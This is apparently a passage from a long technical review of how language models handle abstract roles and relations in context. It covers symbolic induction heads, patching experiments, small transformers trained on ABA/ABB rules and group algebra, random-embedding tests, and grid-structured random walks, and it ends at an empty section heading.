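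Symbolic induction heads are unlikely to be just ordinary induction heads, even though they perform the same operation on roles instead of tokens, because the two scores correlate very weakly (r = 0.13, or 0.11 in the final version of the paper). The correlation with function-vector heads was very high, at 0.82 in the first version and 0.86 in the final one, and Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same.

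Yang and colleagues calculated the function-vector scores on ABA and ABB prompts, by shuffling the answers in the examples. The correlation therefore shows that two methods find the same heads for one task. It doesn't show whether the heads behind capitals and antonyms also complete patterns of arbitrary tokens, so the argument from content independence still lacks the premise that the same components handle familiar and arbitrary content.

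The final version of the paper extends the search to 13 models from four families. With ten examples, the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were nearly perfect, and all had heads of all three kinds. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads, though they had heads with significant effects at the other two stages. The largest GPT-2 isn't much smaller than the smallest Gemma, so size alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The amount of training text may matter more.

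### Patching between prompts that share no tokens

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tracked the same three stages as the number of examples grew from none to ten. The study used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, which need more examples than Llama 70B. Gemma, for instance, completed 17% of ABA prompts correctly after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten.

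Largely the same heads were involved regardless of the number of examples, especially in Gemma and Llama. In Gemma, at least four of the five highest-scoring symbolic induction heads stayed the same each time the number of examples changed, compared with about 0.12 heads expected by chance. Their effects grew by as much as eight times. Wessel concludes that the circuit is detectable well before the model is accurate. However, the scores came only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so at 17% accuracy they describe the minority of cases in which the circuit presumably worked.

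Patching gives better evidence because it also tests cases where the model fails. Wessel saved the outputs of the heads in all three stages from a run with ten examples and patched them into a run with one. Gemma's accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88%. When the prompt contained only an unfinished trio such as "ks ^ ixe ^", the model had no rule to follow and gave the ABA answer 1% of the time. Patching raised this to 56%. Symbol abstraction heads played no part in this second test because they work at the third item of each example, and the prompt had no examples.

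These increases overstate how much of the effect comes from the rule. Both runs had the same unfinished trio, so patching the retrieval heads could also carry over the answer "ks". Patching only the retrieval heads raised Gemma's accuracy on one-example prompts from 17% to 67%. Wessel argues that if the heads had merely injected the answer, accuracy would have reached 99%, as in the ten-example run, but a few heads might inject an answer only partly.

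A stricter experiment patched only the symbolic induction heads, from prompts that followed the same rule but shared no tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | One example: no patch | Same tokens | Different tokens | No examples: no patch | Same tokens | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ABA | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 23.0 |
| Gemma, ABB | 57.0 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 7.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 |
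| Llama, ABA | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 2.5 | 35.5 | 38.5 |
| Llama, ABB | 66.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 1.0 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen, ABA | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen, ABB | 55.0 | 86.0 | 68.5 | 2.5 | 51.5 | 26.5 |

In Llama, changing all the tokens makes practically no difference. In Gemma, patches from prompts with other tokens achieve about 70% of the improvement on ABA, and in Qwen they often achieve only about half. Content independence is therefore nearly complete in Llama but partial in Gemma and Qwen, where the heads also carry some token-specific information.

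The results without examples come close to the strict definition of content independence. The source and target prompts share no tokens, and the source alone determines whether Llama gives the first item or the second. But the patch succeeded on fewer than 40% of Llama's prompts, and the full test would also require it to override an opposing rule, which was absent here.

Wessel also built a function vector for each rule by averaging the outputs of 29 heads over many ten-example prompts, which should remove most token-specific information. When Wessel added the vector to Gemma's state at 25 times its normal size, in prompts without examples, accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 86%. At normal size, accuracy was only 2%. With the retrieval heads ablated, the enlarged vector gave only 13%, so the model needs those heads to turn the rule into a token. With the symbolic induction heads ablated, accuracy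 was still 65%, and on ABB their removal made no difference, so the vector can replace much of what those heads contribute.

### Copying is content-independent too

At the final caret of "ks ^ ixe ^", "ks" is three tokens back and "ixe" is one token back. An attention head that always copies from three tokens back completes every ABA prompt, whatever the tokens are. It is content-independent, but the only relation it represents is distance in the text. Wessel acknowledges that the task amounts to a table with three columns and a copy operation. If copying is enough to pass, content independence is a poor test of relational abstraction.

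The role pair addresses this objection. A fixed rule of copying from three tokens back would get ABA right and ABB wrong, so a model that gets both right must choose between two distances based on which items matched in the complete trios. The copied token is "ks" in both prompts of the role pair, so a head that only carries that token has no effect. A head that scores highly there must therefore carry information about which item to copy, which requires the model to have already compared the items in the examples.

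This reply works for the circuit as a whole, but it leaves the symbolic induction heads with only a simple role. No token repeats in Wessel's prompts without examples, so there is no sameness for the heads to represent. Patching these heads still makes the model produce the first or the second item. An instruction like "copy the first item" would have that effect, and Todd and colleagues had already found function vectors for copying the first or last item of a list.

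Yang and colleagues also tested how symbolic induction heads find the right items in the examples, and the results support the same conclusion. A head could find an item by its position in the pattern, such as third, or by the role of the item before it, such as B. The patterns ABA and ABB can't distinguish these methods, because the third item always follows a B. In the longer patterns AABA, ABCB and ABCC, which can distinguish them, the heads' queries and keys correlated much more strongly with position (0.63 and 0.73) than with the preceding role (0.33 and 0.29).

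The first stage, where the model detects which items are the same, is therefore the part of the circuit that most clearly deals with a relation, but the causal evidence for it is less complete. Wessel did not patch symbol abstraction heads between prompts with different tokens. With the same tokens and one example, patching these heads alone raised accuracy on ABA from 59.5% to 82% in Llama and from 27% to 57% in Qwen, but only from 16.5% to 19.5% in Gemma. The evidence that the heads' outputs mark roles the same way for any tokens comes from the linear probe on Llama 70B, which does not show how later layers use those outputs.

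### Relations other than sameness

The final version of the paper by Yang and colleagues also covers two tasks in which matching identical tokens isn't enough. In letter-string analogies, the prompt shows changes such as "i j k" to "i j l", where the last letter moves forward by one, or "j k l" to "i k l", where the first letter moves back by one. After two examples, Llama 70B solved 99.2% of the forward problems and 82.0% of the backward ones. In verbal analogies, the model had to supply an antonym or a synonym. The same word could again be the answer under either relation, since "idle" is the opposite of "energetic" and a synonym of "lazy".

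The researchers found the three stages in both tasks. That is weaker support than it may seem, because almost any solution would produce a similar sequence. Information about the relation has to start in the examples, move to the last position and affect the answer there, and in a transformer it can only do so in that order. A better question is whether the same heads are involved, which the correlations between their scores address:

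| Relations compared | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA with ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Next with previous letter | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Antonym with synonym | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |

For antonyms and synonyms, the heads that score highest as symbolic induction heads on one relation tend to score low or below zero on the other. This does not appear to be a general mechanism that works on roles whatever the relation. The correlations between verbal analogies and the ABA and ABB patterns were 0.36 for symbolic induction heads, 0.08 for symbol abstraction heads and −0.10 for retrieval heads. The heads that handle arbitrary tokens therefore overlap somewhat with those that handle familiar relations at the middle stage, symbolic induction, but hardly at all at the symbol abstraction stage, which would detect the relation.

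In the letter strings, copying and applying the relation are separate steps. Feed-forward layers had most of their effect after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model first fetches a letter from the query and then converts it into the next or previous one. Wessel found that after two examples, Gemma gave the right last letter in every backward problem, where that letter stays the same, but gave the right first letter, which has to change, only 23.6% of the time. The symbolic induction head and the retrieval head with the largest effects were the same as for ABA and ABB, while the leading symbol abstraction heads were different. The shared heads may therefore select and copy items, and the model must have learned the order of the alphabet in training.

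Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested directly whether an operation on one sequence carries over to another. The study used Qwen 2.5 7B and sequences of 16 items with the same structure, including the numbers 0 to 15 and the letters a to p, each of which wraps round at the end. To get a vector for the change from "next" to "previous", Shan gave the model both questions about the number 3 and subtracted one internal state from the other:

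difference for 3 = state for "previous, 3" − state for "next, 3"

Shan then added this difference to the state for "next, i", which is predicted to shift the answer from "j" to "h". Each number is paired with the letter five places after its corresponding letter, so 3 is paired with "i" rather than "d". This offset matters because the difference could contain the answers to the original questions, 2 and 4, which correspond to "c" and "e" and are not answers for "i".

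The effect averaged 0.55 over both directions (numbers to letters and letters to numbers), on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the full shift from one answer to the other. Random vectors of the same length had an effect of about 0.03. A difference for the wrong operation had an effect of about 0.29, so only about half of the original effect is specific to the right operation. That specific part was 0.37 in one direction and 0.16 in the other. A wrong difference might work partly because it also points away from "next", but Shan's data are not enough to tell.

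To guard against lucky results, Shan fixed 36 combinations of prompt wording, sequences and operations before looking at the confirmation data, and required a combination to pass on two separate sets of runs. Only the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, with one of the two wordings, passed both times. The reverse change, from "previous" to "next", passed the first time and failed the second. Shan didn't run the patching test on many of the other combinations because the model made too many mistakes, so they aren't evidence against transfer. Repeating the successful test with different software gave the same figures, but the model and inputs were also the same, so this mainly rules out a software error.

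Shan's result goes further than ABA in one respect, because order is a richer relation than sameness and the two sequences share no items. But numbers and letters are among the most familiar sequences. The model has already learned what follows 3 and what follows "i", so the transferred vector may only need to make it look up the previous item instead of the next one. With arbitrary tokens, the model would have to get the order from the prompt.

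## Small models trained from scratch, where what is new is known exactly

Researchers who train a small model from scratch generate all of its training data with a short program, so they know exactly which patterns and relations are new to it. They can't be certain of this for Llama or Qwen, because nobody can list everything in those models' training data. With a small model, researchers can have the program leave out a word, use a word in only one role or hold back a whole family of relations. They can then repeat the training with one thing changed to study what causes a model to compute with roles.

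Results from small models trained from scratch may not apply to large models. A small model of this kind usually sees a single task, often millions of times, and never has to learn it alongside the grammar, facts and everything else in ordinary text. Its solution may also depend on details of the task that don't occur in real text.

### Swapping a role and counting the flips

Li and Webb trained 12-layer models with the GPT-2 Small design on prompts of five tokens. Each prompt contains one complete trio and the first two tokens of another. For example, with nonsense words as tokens, "blick dax blick tam zor" should be followed by "tam", and "blick dax dax tam zor" by "zor". The program drew four new tokens for every prompt, so in the basic version of the task the rule can't be inferred from any single token.

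The third token is the one that distinguishes the rules. To change its role, the researchers first averaged the model's state at that position over 1,000 ABA prompts, which gives a vector e_A for each layer. They did the same for 1,000 ABB prompts to get e_B. Both sets used the same tokens, so the two averages differ only because of the rule. For a new ABA prompt, the intervention is:

new state at the third token = old state − e_A + e_B

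They apply this at every layer and leave the tokens unchanged. For an ABB prompt, they exchange e_A and e_B. Suppose role A adds (2, 0) to the state, role B adds (0, 2), and the word "blick" adds (1, 4). The state at the second "blick" is then (3, 4), and the swap changes it to (3, 4) − (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 6). The new state still includes the (1, 4) from "blick", but the role is now B.

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives exactly the answer that the opposite rule would produce. The averages come from one set of prompts and the test prompts use fresh tokens, so a high flip rate requires a role code that works across tokens. The swap also has to override a rule that the prompt demonstrates. Wessel's patches did not have to do this, because they were made into prompts without examples. But the swap changes the whole state at one position, so it does not identify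 the components that wrote the role there.

| What the researchers varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Vocabulary size | 50: 0%; 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of tokens that appear in only one role | 100%: near 0% | 0%: 98% |

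The rows are not equally informative. Models trained on very few prompts memorised them and failed on new ones, so their lack of a usable role code is unsurprising. The comparison between two rules and ten changes the length of the patterns as well as their number, because the two rules had three items each and the ten had five, as in ABCBA. The rows also come from separate experiments with different amounts of data, so percentages are not directly comparable across rows.

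The last row matters most for the dispute about retrieval. At the extreme setting, half of the vocabulary appeared only as A and the other half only as B. Models at every setting scored near the maximum on ordinary test prompts, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero as more tokens were restricted to one role.

### The reversed-role test

Li and Webb also found a behavioural test that distinguishes the models. They kept the rules but swapped the two lists of tokens, so that every token that had always been an A became a B and vice versa.

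Suppose that "blick" and "tam" were always A in training, and "dax" and "zor" always B. The model could then solve "blick dax blick tam zor" by copying the first word of the new trio if the third word of the prompt is an A word, and the second otherwise. On the reversed prompt, "dax blick dax zor tam", the correct answer is "zor", but a model using this shortcut would copy "tam" because the third word is a B word. A model that compares the third word with the first two would still answer "zor".

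With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models whose training tokens could take either role did well on this test, and models whose tokens were all tied to one role failed it. With a large vocabulary, models passed at every setting, even when a shortcut would have been enough in training. Li and Webb had expected diversity to make shortcuts less useful, possibly because a model using a shortcut based on types must learn each token's type separately, while it needs to learn a comparison only once.

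The flip rate in these experiments also comes from reversed-role prompts, so the two results are not independent. Passing the test does not quite prove that a model compares words. A model could instead sort the words into two types and answer with the word in the new trio that has the same type as the third word. It would get every reversed prompt right, because the types change places throughout the prompt. Prompts made only of words from one list would rule this out.

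The flip rate also depends on when it is measured. With 50 tokens, the 12-layer model had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, but the rate rose sharply after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A model with two layers and about half a million parameters learned more slowly, but its flip rate was already 96% by the time it became accurate. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small to use the statistical solution. If so, a larger model may need more varied data before it stops using that solution. It is unknown whether this holds for models trained on ordinary text.

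### How much depends on attention

The small models reproduced only part of the circuit that Yang, Campbell and colleagues had traced in Llama 70B. Three heads in one early layer had the attention patterns and outputs of symbol abstraction heads, but Li and Webb found no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads.

The small models apply the rule differently. At the last position, early layers keep the two words of the new trio in separate parts of the state, one for role A and one for role B, and the output layer always reads from the same part. Under one rule, the layers in between leave the words in place, and under the second rule they rotate the state so that the other word ends up in the part the output layer reads.

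Probes support this account. Li and Webb trained a classifier on ABA prompts to detect whether the first word of the new trio was the correct answer, then tested it on ABB prompts, where that word has the same role but is the wrong answer. The classifier always followed the word's role in layers 0 to 4 and always followed the answer from layer 7 onwards. Li and Webb suspect that models need more rules, and more uncertainty about which rule applies, before they develop the remaining heads, but nobody has tested this yet.

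Li and Webb altered the transformer to test how far the result depends on attention, which is well suited to detecting repeated tokens. Giving each position its own feed-forward weights left the flip rate at 100%, as did forcing queries, keys and values to be identical. The flip rate was still about 90% when a small network replaced the usual query-key comparison. They also removed attention and trained a plain feed-forward network on the joined embeddings of all the tokens. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although it took about 40,000 steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. How the feed-forward network represents roles is still unknown.

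*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) describes a family of tasks in which a network trains on one alphabet and is tested on symbols it has never seen. One simple task is to label "AA" as same and "AB" as different. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) trained a plain feed-forward network on half of the symbols and tested it on the other half. The network was nearly perfect on the unseen half once there were more than about 4,000 symbols in total.

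Whether a network learns the relation can depend on the training regime as well as on the diversity of the data. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) compares two regimes in which the same kind of network can learn to tell same from different. In the "rich" regime, training reshapes the network's internal features, and the network learns from few examples and ignores irrelevant details of the input. In the "lazy" regime, the features barely change, and the network needs exhaustive data and remains sensitive to those details.

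Li and Webb found much the same pattern in a second task, where the model must track which items belong together. For example, the answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". They estimated codes for "first pair" and "second pair" from half of the names, then swapped the two codes in tests on the other half. When tokens could be either names or attributes in training, the swap made the model give the other person's attribute in every case. The rate was 44% when each token had only one of these roles. The effect of diversity is therefore not limited to ABA and ABB, though this task also amounts to matching a repeated token.

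### Algebra with letters that change meaning

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trains small transformers on a richer problem than sameness, using tokens with no fixed meaning. Each training sequence is a list of facts such as "kp = m", which means that combining k with p gives m. The letters stand for elements of a group, and their assignment changes with every sequence. In one sequence k might be a quarter turn of a square, and in the next it might be the number 5. The embedding of "k" therefore cannot hold anything useful about how k combines with other letters.

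A group is a set with an operation that obeys three laws. The placement of brackets makes no difference, so (xy)z = x(yz). One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it. Every element has an inverse, and combining the two gives the identity. For example, the numbers 0 to 3 form a group under addition on a four-hour clock, where 3 + 2 = 1 and 0 is the identity. In the table below, d, k, p and m stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The accuracies come from the study's main model, a four-layer transformer, when it was given 50 facts chosen so that the strategy in question would work.

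| Strategy | Facts in the prompt | Query | How the answer follows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | kp = m | kp = ? | The same fact is there: m | 100% |
| Copying in the other order | pk = m | kp = ? | Assume that order makes no difference: m | 98% |
| Recognising the identity | dm = m | dp = ? | d left m unchanged, so it leaves p unchanged: p | 99% |
| Cancellation | kd = k, kk = p, pp = d, mk = d | kp = ? | The letters in play are d, k, p and m. The first two facts rule out k and p, and the third rules out d: m | 97% |
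| Associative composition | kk = p, mk = d, dk = k | mp = ? | mp = m(kk) = (mk)k = dk: k | 60% |

Cancellation works because, in a group, combining k with two different elements always gives different results. If kd = k, then kp must be something else. Likewise, if pp = d, no other letter followed by p can give d. The method works by elimination, like filling in the last empty square of a sudoku row, and doesn't require knowing what the letters stand for.

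The model only partly learned associative composition, the one strategy in the table that chains several results together. Its accuracy on those problems fell to 40% with 200 facts.

Much of the training task can be solved without algebra. Averaged over sequences of different lengths, copying the answer from an identical fact solves 67.9% of the problems, and copying it from a fact with its letters in the other order solves another 12.1%. A single attention head does most of this copying. The head is content-independent, but it doesn't check whether the answer it copies is correct. When Todd and colleagues put a false duplicate of a fact in the prompt, the head promoted the false answer along with the true one. In groups where order matters, such as the rotations and reflections of a square, it usually promoted the letter it attended to even when that letter was wrong.

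So the researchers tested the model on queries whose answer appears nowhere in the sequence in either order. It was still close to perfect once it had enough facts. Interventions partly explained how. For a query that includes the identity, one head raises the scores of both letters in the query, and the copying head lowers the score of the identity. The researchers reproduced the effect for ordinary queries by shifting the model's state towards its state for identity queries and adding a false fact that made the left-hand letter look like the identity. The model then gave the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time.

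The relation itself can also be new. Todd and colleagues trained the model on cyclic groups with three to ten elements and on the symmetry groups of the triangle, square and pentagon, then tested it on eight-element groups that were not in the training data. Accuracy was again nearly perfect. These groups have new multiplication tables but obey the same laws, so the same strategies still apply.

Tables that break some of the group laws show which properties the model relies on. The model did well on semigroups, where the placement of brackets makes no difference but there need not be an identity or inverses. On quasigroups, where each result appears once in every row and column but the placement of brackets can matter, its accuracy never exceeded 50%. When the researchers selected quasigroup problems solvable by cancellation, accuracy reached 100% with about 50 facts. On magmas, whose tables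 can be arbitrary, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Nothing in an arbitrary table determines a missing entry, so the collapse is not evidence against abstraction. The quasigroup results are more informative, because the model succeeds where a law it uses still holds and often fails where that law does not. Retrieving associations between letters would not explain this pattern.

### Tokens without a trained embedding

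The algebra model's 16 letters were familiar from training, even though their meanings changed. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) replaced a word's embedding with a random vector. They use the term structural in-context learning for a model's ability to still do a task from the prompt when given such a vector, because the model can rely only on the structure of the sentence or task. Ordinary in-context learning, which they call conditional, may depend on what the embeddings contain.

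A person who reads "the gluck is wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective. To test whether BERT models could do the same, researchers trained a probe to tell nouns from adjectives in ordinary sentences, using the states in a middle layer. They then put random vectors in both blanks in "The … is …". They did this for versions of the models saved at different points in training. The probe's accuracy on the random vectors rose early in training and then fell to chance.

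A probe only shows whether information has the form the probe is designed to detect, but the same thing happened to a generative model's answers. Pythia 1.4B had to complete syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", and the researchers compared the probabilities of Z and Y. When all three were ordinary letters, accuracy kept improving until it was almost perfect. When X was an unseen token, accuracy rose for a while and then dropped below chance.

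GPT-2 Large did even worse. With an unseen X, it chose Z only 2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It consistently preferred Y, the letter that had followed "All X are" in the first premise. Simple copying would produce this result, although Anand and colleagues did not trace the cause.

They attribute the general decline to training, which moves embeddings away from their random starting points. In a small model they trained, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters, and random vectors lay far from both. The model lost its ability to handle random vectors at about the time its embeddings began to encode which words were nouns. It could then look up a word's part of speech and had less need to infer it.

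The remedy is to make the information stored in the embeddings unreliable. When the researchers reset all the embeddings every 1,000 steps, the small model stayed nearly perfect on random vectors but could no longer store anything in its embeddings. When they reset the embeddings only during an early part of training, the model both memorised common words and inferred the roles of rare and unseen ones.

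A variant for GPT-2 Large, which was already trained, added 2,000 training steps on Wikipedia sentences in which about a tenth of the tokens had random embeddings, and restored the original embeddings after every step. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary letters hardly changed (93.3% before and 92.3% after). The same extra training without random embeddings left accuracy on unseen tokens far below chance.

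More recent experiments show how easily further training can remove the ability. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports research that an AI system called Qiushi Engine carried out autonomously. One task gives four objects with their attributes and asks for the attribute of one, as in "fep? blick red, dax green, fep blue, wug yellow". Some test symbols had never appeared in the training for this task.

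After the initial training, accuracy was 100% for familiar symbols and 87.5% for unseen ones, where guessing would give 25%. The system then continued training in three ways:

| Further training | Familiar symbols | Unseen symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the whole sequence | 87.2% | 40.2% |
| Predict the whole sequence, with extra weight on the answer | 100% | 75.5% |
| Alternate between the answer and the whole sequence | 100% | 83.3% |

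The figures are averages over only two training runs, both chosen because the model had initially learned to handle unseen symbols. They show that a model can lose this ability, but not how often models acquire it.

Before further training on whole sequences, the model's state at the right attribute differed from its state at the other three in a consistent direction. Removing this signal lowered accuracy on unseen symbols from 87.5% to 25%. Moving it to another attribute made the model choose that attribute 67.6% of the time, but only 31.4% of the time after the further training. During that training, the signal weakened for all symbols, then recovered for familiar ones without a comparable recovery for unseen ones. The model could still answer questions about a familiar object when the rest of the list contained unfamiliar ones, so the difficulty was in using an unfamiliar symbol as the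 query.

### Missing abstraction or a malformed input

A model that has an abstract rule may still fail on an untrained token because it cannot process that token, just as a person who knows a rule might fail to apply it if the words were smudged.

*To See the Unseen* (2026) finds that the embeddings of tokens missing from the training data collapse to nearly the same vector during training. If U and V are two such tokens, "U V U" and "U V V" are both represented as roughly one token repeated three times, so no circuit could determine which rule applies. The problem goes away with a combination of an architecture that makes copying easier, more varied symbols in training, and embeddings that are frozen or periodically reset.

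The other difficulty is producing unseen symbols as output. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (2026) distinguishes this from classifying strings that contain them. Earlier work found that transformers can learn to classify such strings but may fail when the answer is an unseen symbol. An unseen token was never the right answer in training, so the model has not learned when to give it a high score. In an ABA prompt, the model could identify the first word as the one that comes next and still be unable to output it.

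The failure on syllogisms must come from how the layers between input and output handle a vector unlike any they were trained on. Neither of the problems above explains it. X was the only unseen symbol, so the model had no other unseen symbol to confuse it with, and the answer was a familiar letter. In the attribute task, the same symbols had worked well before the further training, though that training might also have changed their embeddings.

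These failures are better read as showing that the computation has a limited range. An attention head that compares two words may rely on the directions in which trained embeddings vary, so it may work for every word in the vocabulary but make errors on a random vector. Such a head is content-independent across the whole vocabulary. This counts against familiarity-based retrieval, though it falls short of a rule in Marcus's sense, which covers every possible instance. Failure with an untrained token is therefore only weak evidence against abstraction, although success is strong evidence for it.

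Some simple precautions would make failures more informative. Researchers could give unseen tokens random embeddings with the same length and spread as trained ones, confirm that the model can tell two such tokens apart, and ask for a familiar answer such as "same" or "different". If the model still fails, the input or output is less likely to be the cause.

### Aligned embeddings and remapped positions

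Some mechanisms that complete analogies would not work for new words, even in principle. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two sets of entities with the same network of relations. If a and b in the first set were related by r, so were their counterparts a′ and b′ in the second. The models learned these relations and most of the counterpart pairs, then had to name counterparts they had not been shown.

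It solved the problem in its embeddings. Because a and a′ took part in matching relations, training arranged the two sets in similar shapes. A single vector f, which belongs to the token for "counterpart", then leads from any entity to its partner:

embedding of the counterpart ≈ embedding of the entity + f

Suppose that a = (0, 0), b = (2, 1), a′ = (0, 3) and b′ = (2, 4). The known pair a and a′ gives f = a′ − a = (0, 3), and b + f = (2, 4), which is b′, although the model never saw b and b′ together as counterparts. The model therefore infers b′ from relations instead of retrieving a stored pair. But this works only because training has placed b and b′ so that they also differ by f. A new entity with an arbitrary embedding has not been positioned this way, so the mechanism could not find its counterpart.

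Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, prove a related result for a simplified transformer. If the model first learns that robins and finches both have feathers, training gives the two words similar internal features. When it then learns that robins are birds, it also concludes that finches are birds. If it learns that robins are birds before it learns what robins and finches have in common, it can fit all the facts and still not draw that conclusion. Here too, the analogy depends on the features the model has learned for the particular words.

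Large models may be able to align entities within a single prompt. Minegishi and colleagues gave two Gemma 2 models a prompt describing two small sets with matching relations. In the later layers, the states of corresponding entities moved closer together as the right answer became more likely. Since the prompt supplied the relations, this kind of alignment might not need trained associations between the entities. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational and leave stronger interventions to future work.

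Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced a circuit that ignores what the words mean and keeps track of where they are. Their model is a transformer with two layers that read the prompt and two that write the answer. Each prompt defines some colours and at least two functions, for example:

- A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- B S D = pink blue pink

The question is "A S B". The function S gives the colours of its second argument, its first and its second again, so the answer is "blue red blue". The circuit computes this in three steps. It first identifies which position each colour in the example came from. "Pink" came from D, in third place, and "blue" from B, in first place, so the pattern is third, first, third. Next, it matches those positions to the new arguments, so that first now means A (red) and third means B (blue). Finally, it outputs the colour for each position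 in the pattern, in order.

The model solved 94% of test problems, which used new combinations of colours and functions. To check the circuit, Tang and colleagues swapped the two arguments' position information inside the model. The head that picks the output then attended to the other colour, as predicted. Overall accuracy fell only to 76%, probably because other heads do some of the same work.

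The researchers also trained linear probes to identify the function from the model's internal states, but the probes did no better than chance. So this model seems to have nothing like the function vectors in large models. It infers the pattern from the example each time and has no stored operation to retrieve. This is very different from the embedding mechanism, in which each entity needs a trained position. In Tang's circuit, a colour can fill any place the prompt assigns to it, although the study tested only colours and symbols that the model had seen in training.

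The model can apply new functions to freely reassigned words, but it depends on a fixed word order. When the researchers moved the function symbol to the front, so that "A S B" became "S A B", accuracy fell to chance. The model had learned to identify the function only in second place.

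## Pretrained models given relations they have not met

A model that completes "blick dax blick, fep wug fep, tam zor ?" may only be filling in a pattern it stored from phrases such as "day by day". Success with new words therefore does not show that the model could form a rule it had not already stored.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, found that small models that had learned facts about a set of subjects still could not infer from example pairs which kind of fact a prompt called for until further training gave them practice at it. The small algebra model of Todd and colleagues handled groups that were absent from its training data. However, a short program generated that data, whereas researchers working with a pretrained model first have to establish that a relation is new.

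### How to check that a relation is new

If a developer has published the training text, researchers can search it for n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens). In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) looked for the rules of some invented languages by searching eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. Only one string turned up, no more than four times in any corpus and in unrelated contexts. They also checked which token the n-gram counts would predict after 12 versions of their translation prompts, and only one version led to a token from the correct answer.

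An n-gram search can miss a paraphrase. A corpus with no mention of "-qw" as a past-tense ending may still contain thousands of grammar lessons that teach other past-tense endings. Many developers keep their training text private, so a search of open corpora is only indirect evidence about models such as GPT-4o.

Another method is to invent the relation after the model's training has ended. The training data then can't contain an exact copy of the relation, but it may contain an equivalent. For example, a researcher might combine "change to upper case" with "change to lower case" to get a rule that turns "a" into "A" and "B" into "b", but the programming language Python already has a built-in function that does this.

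Researchers can also generate the relation at random for each prompt. There are about 21 trillion ways to place 16 words on a four-by-four grid, so any particular arrangement is almost certainly new to a model. The grid itself can't be random, because a relation with no structure would leave nothing to infer. Since grids are familiar from tables, street plans and chessboards, researchers can establish that the related pairs are new, but not that the kind of relation is.

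### Familiar words on an arbitrary grid

*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) placed 16 common, unrelated words at random on a grid. A random walk, moving from each word to one of its neighbours, produced a list such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". Llama 3.1 8B was given only this list and had to predict a neighbour of the last word. It became accurate as the list grew. At first, the model's internal states for the words reflected their ordinary meanings. After enough text, words that were neighbours on the grid had similar states, and a two-dimensional plot of the states looked like the grid.

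The usual measure of this change is the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the states of neighbours. Later studies divide it by the total for all pairs:

normalised energy = squared distances between neighbours ÷ squared distances between all pairs

Suppose the words sand, milk, apple and bird lie on a line in that order, and each state is a single number. If the states are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the energy is 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15. If they are 1, 3, 2 and 4, the energy is 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45. Lower energy means the states fit the arrangement better.

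Park and colleagues also arranged the days of the week in a ring in the wrong order. The usual weekly order still dominated the model's states, and the new ring appeared only in weaker components, but the model learned to predict the new neighbours well.

They concluded that the model infers the structure and bases its predictions on it. A simpler explanation is that the model copies from earlier in the walk. Each word in a random walk comes right after one of its neighbours, so an induction circuit, which predicts whatever followed the same word earlier, always predicts a neighbour, which is a valid answer. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reports that ablating the 32 strongest induction heads in the same model reduced accuracy from about 90% to about 40%, while ablating 32 random heads left it at about 85%.

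The grid-like states could be a by-product of copying. The first half of an induction circuit mixes information about the previous word into each word's state, and the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid. Arditi took 16 random vectors and added to each one the average of its neighbours' vectors, and a plot of the results showed a clear grid.

The layout seems to have some effect on the answer. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed three dimensions of the state that contained most of the layout, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random dimensions made no difference. However, the three layout dimensions may simply hold the neighbour information that the copying heads use.

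In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that models use copying and structural inference in parallel. When they patched an internal state from a walk on one graph into a walk on another, the model favoured neighbours from the first graph, even for pairs that had never occurred in the receiving prompt. But those pairs had probably occurred in the prompt that supplied the state, so copying could also explain this result.

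### Encoded but not used

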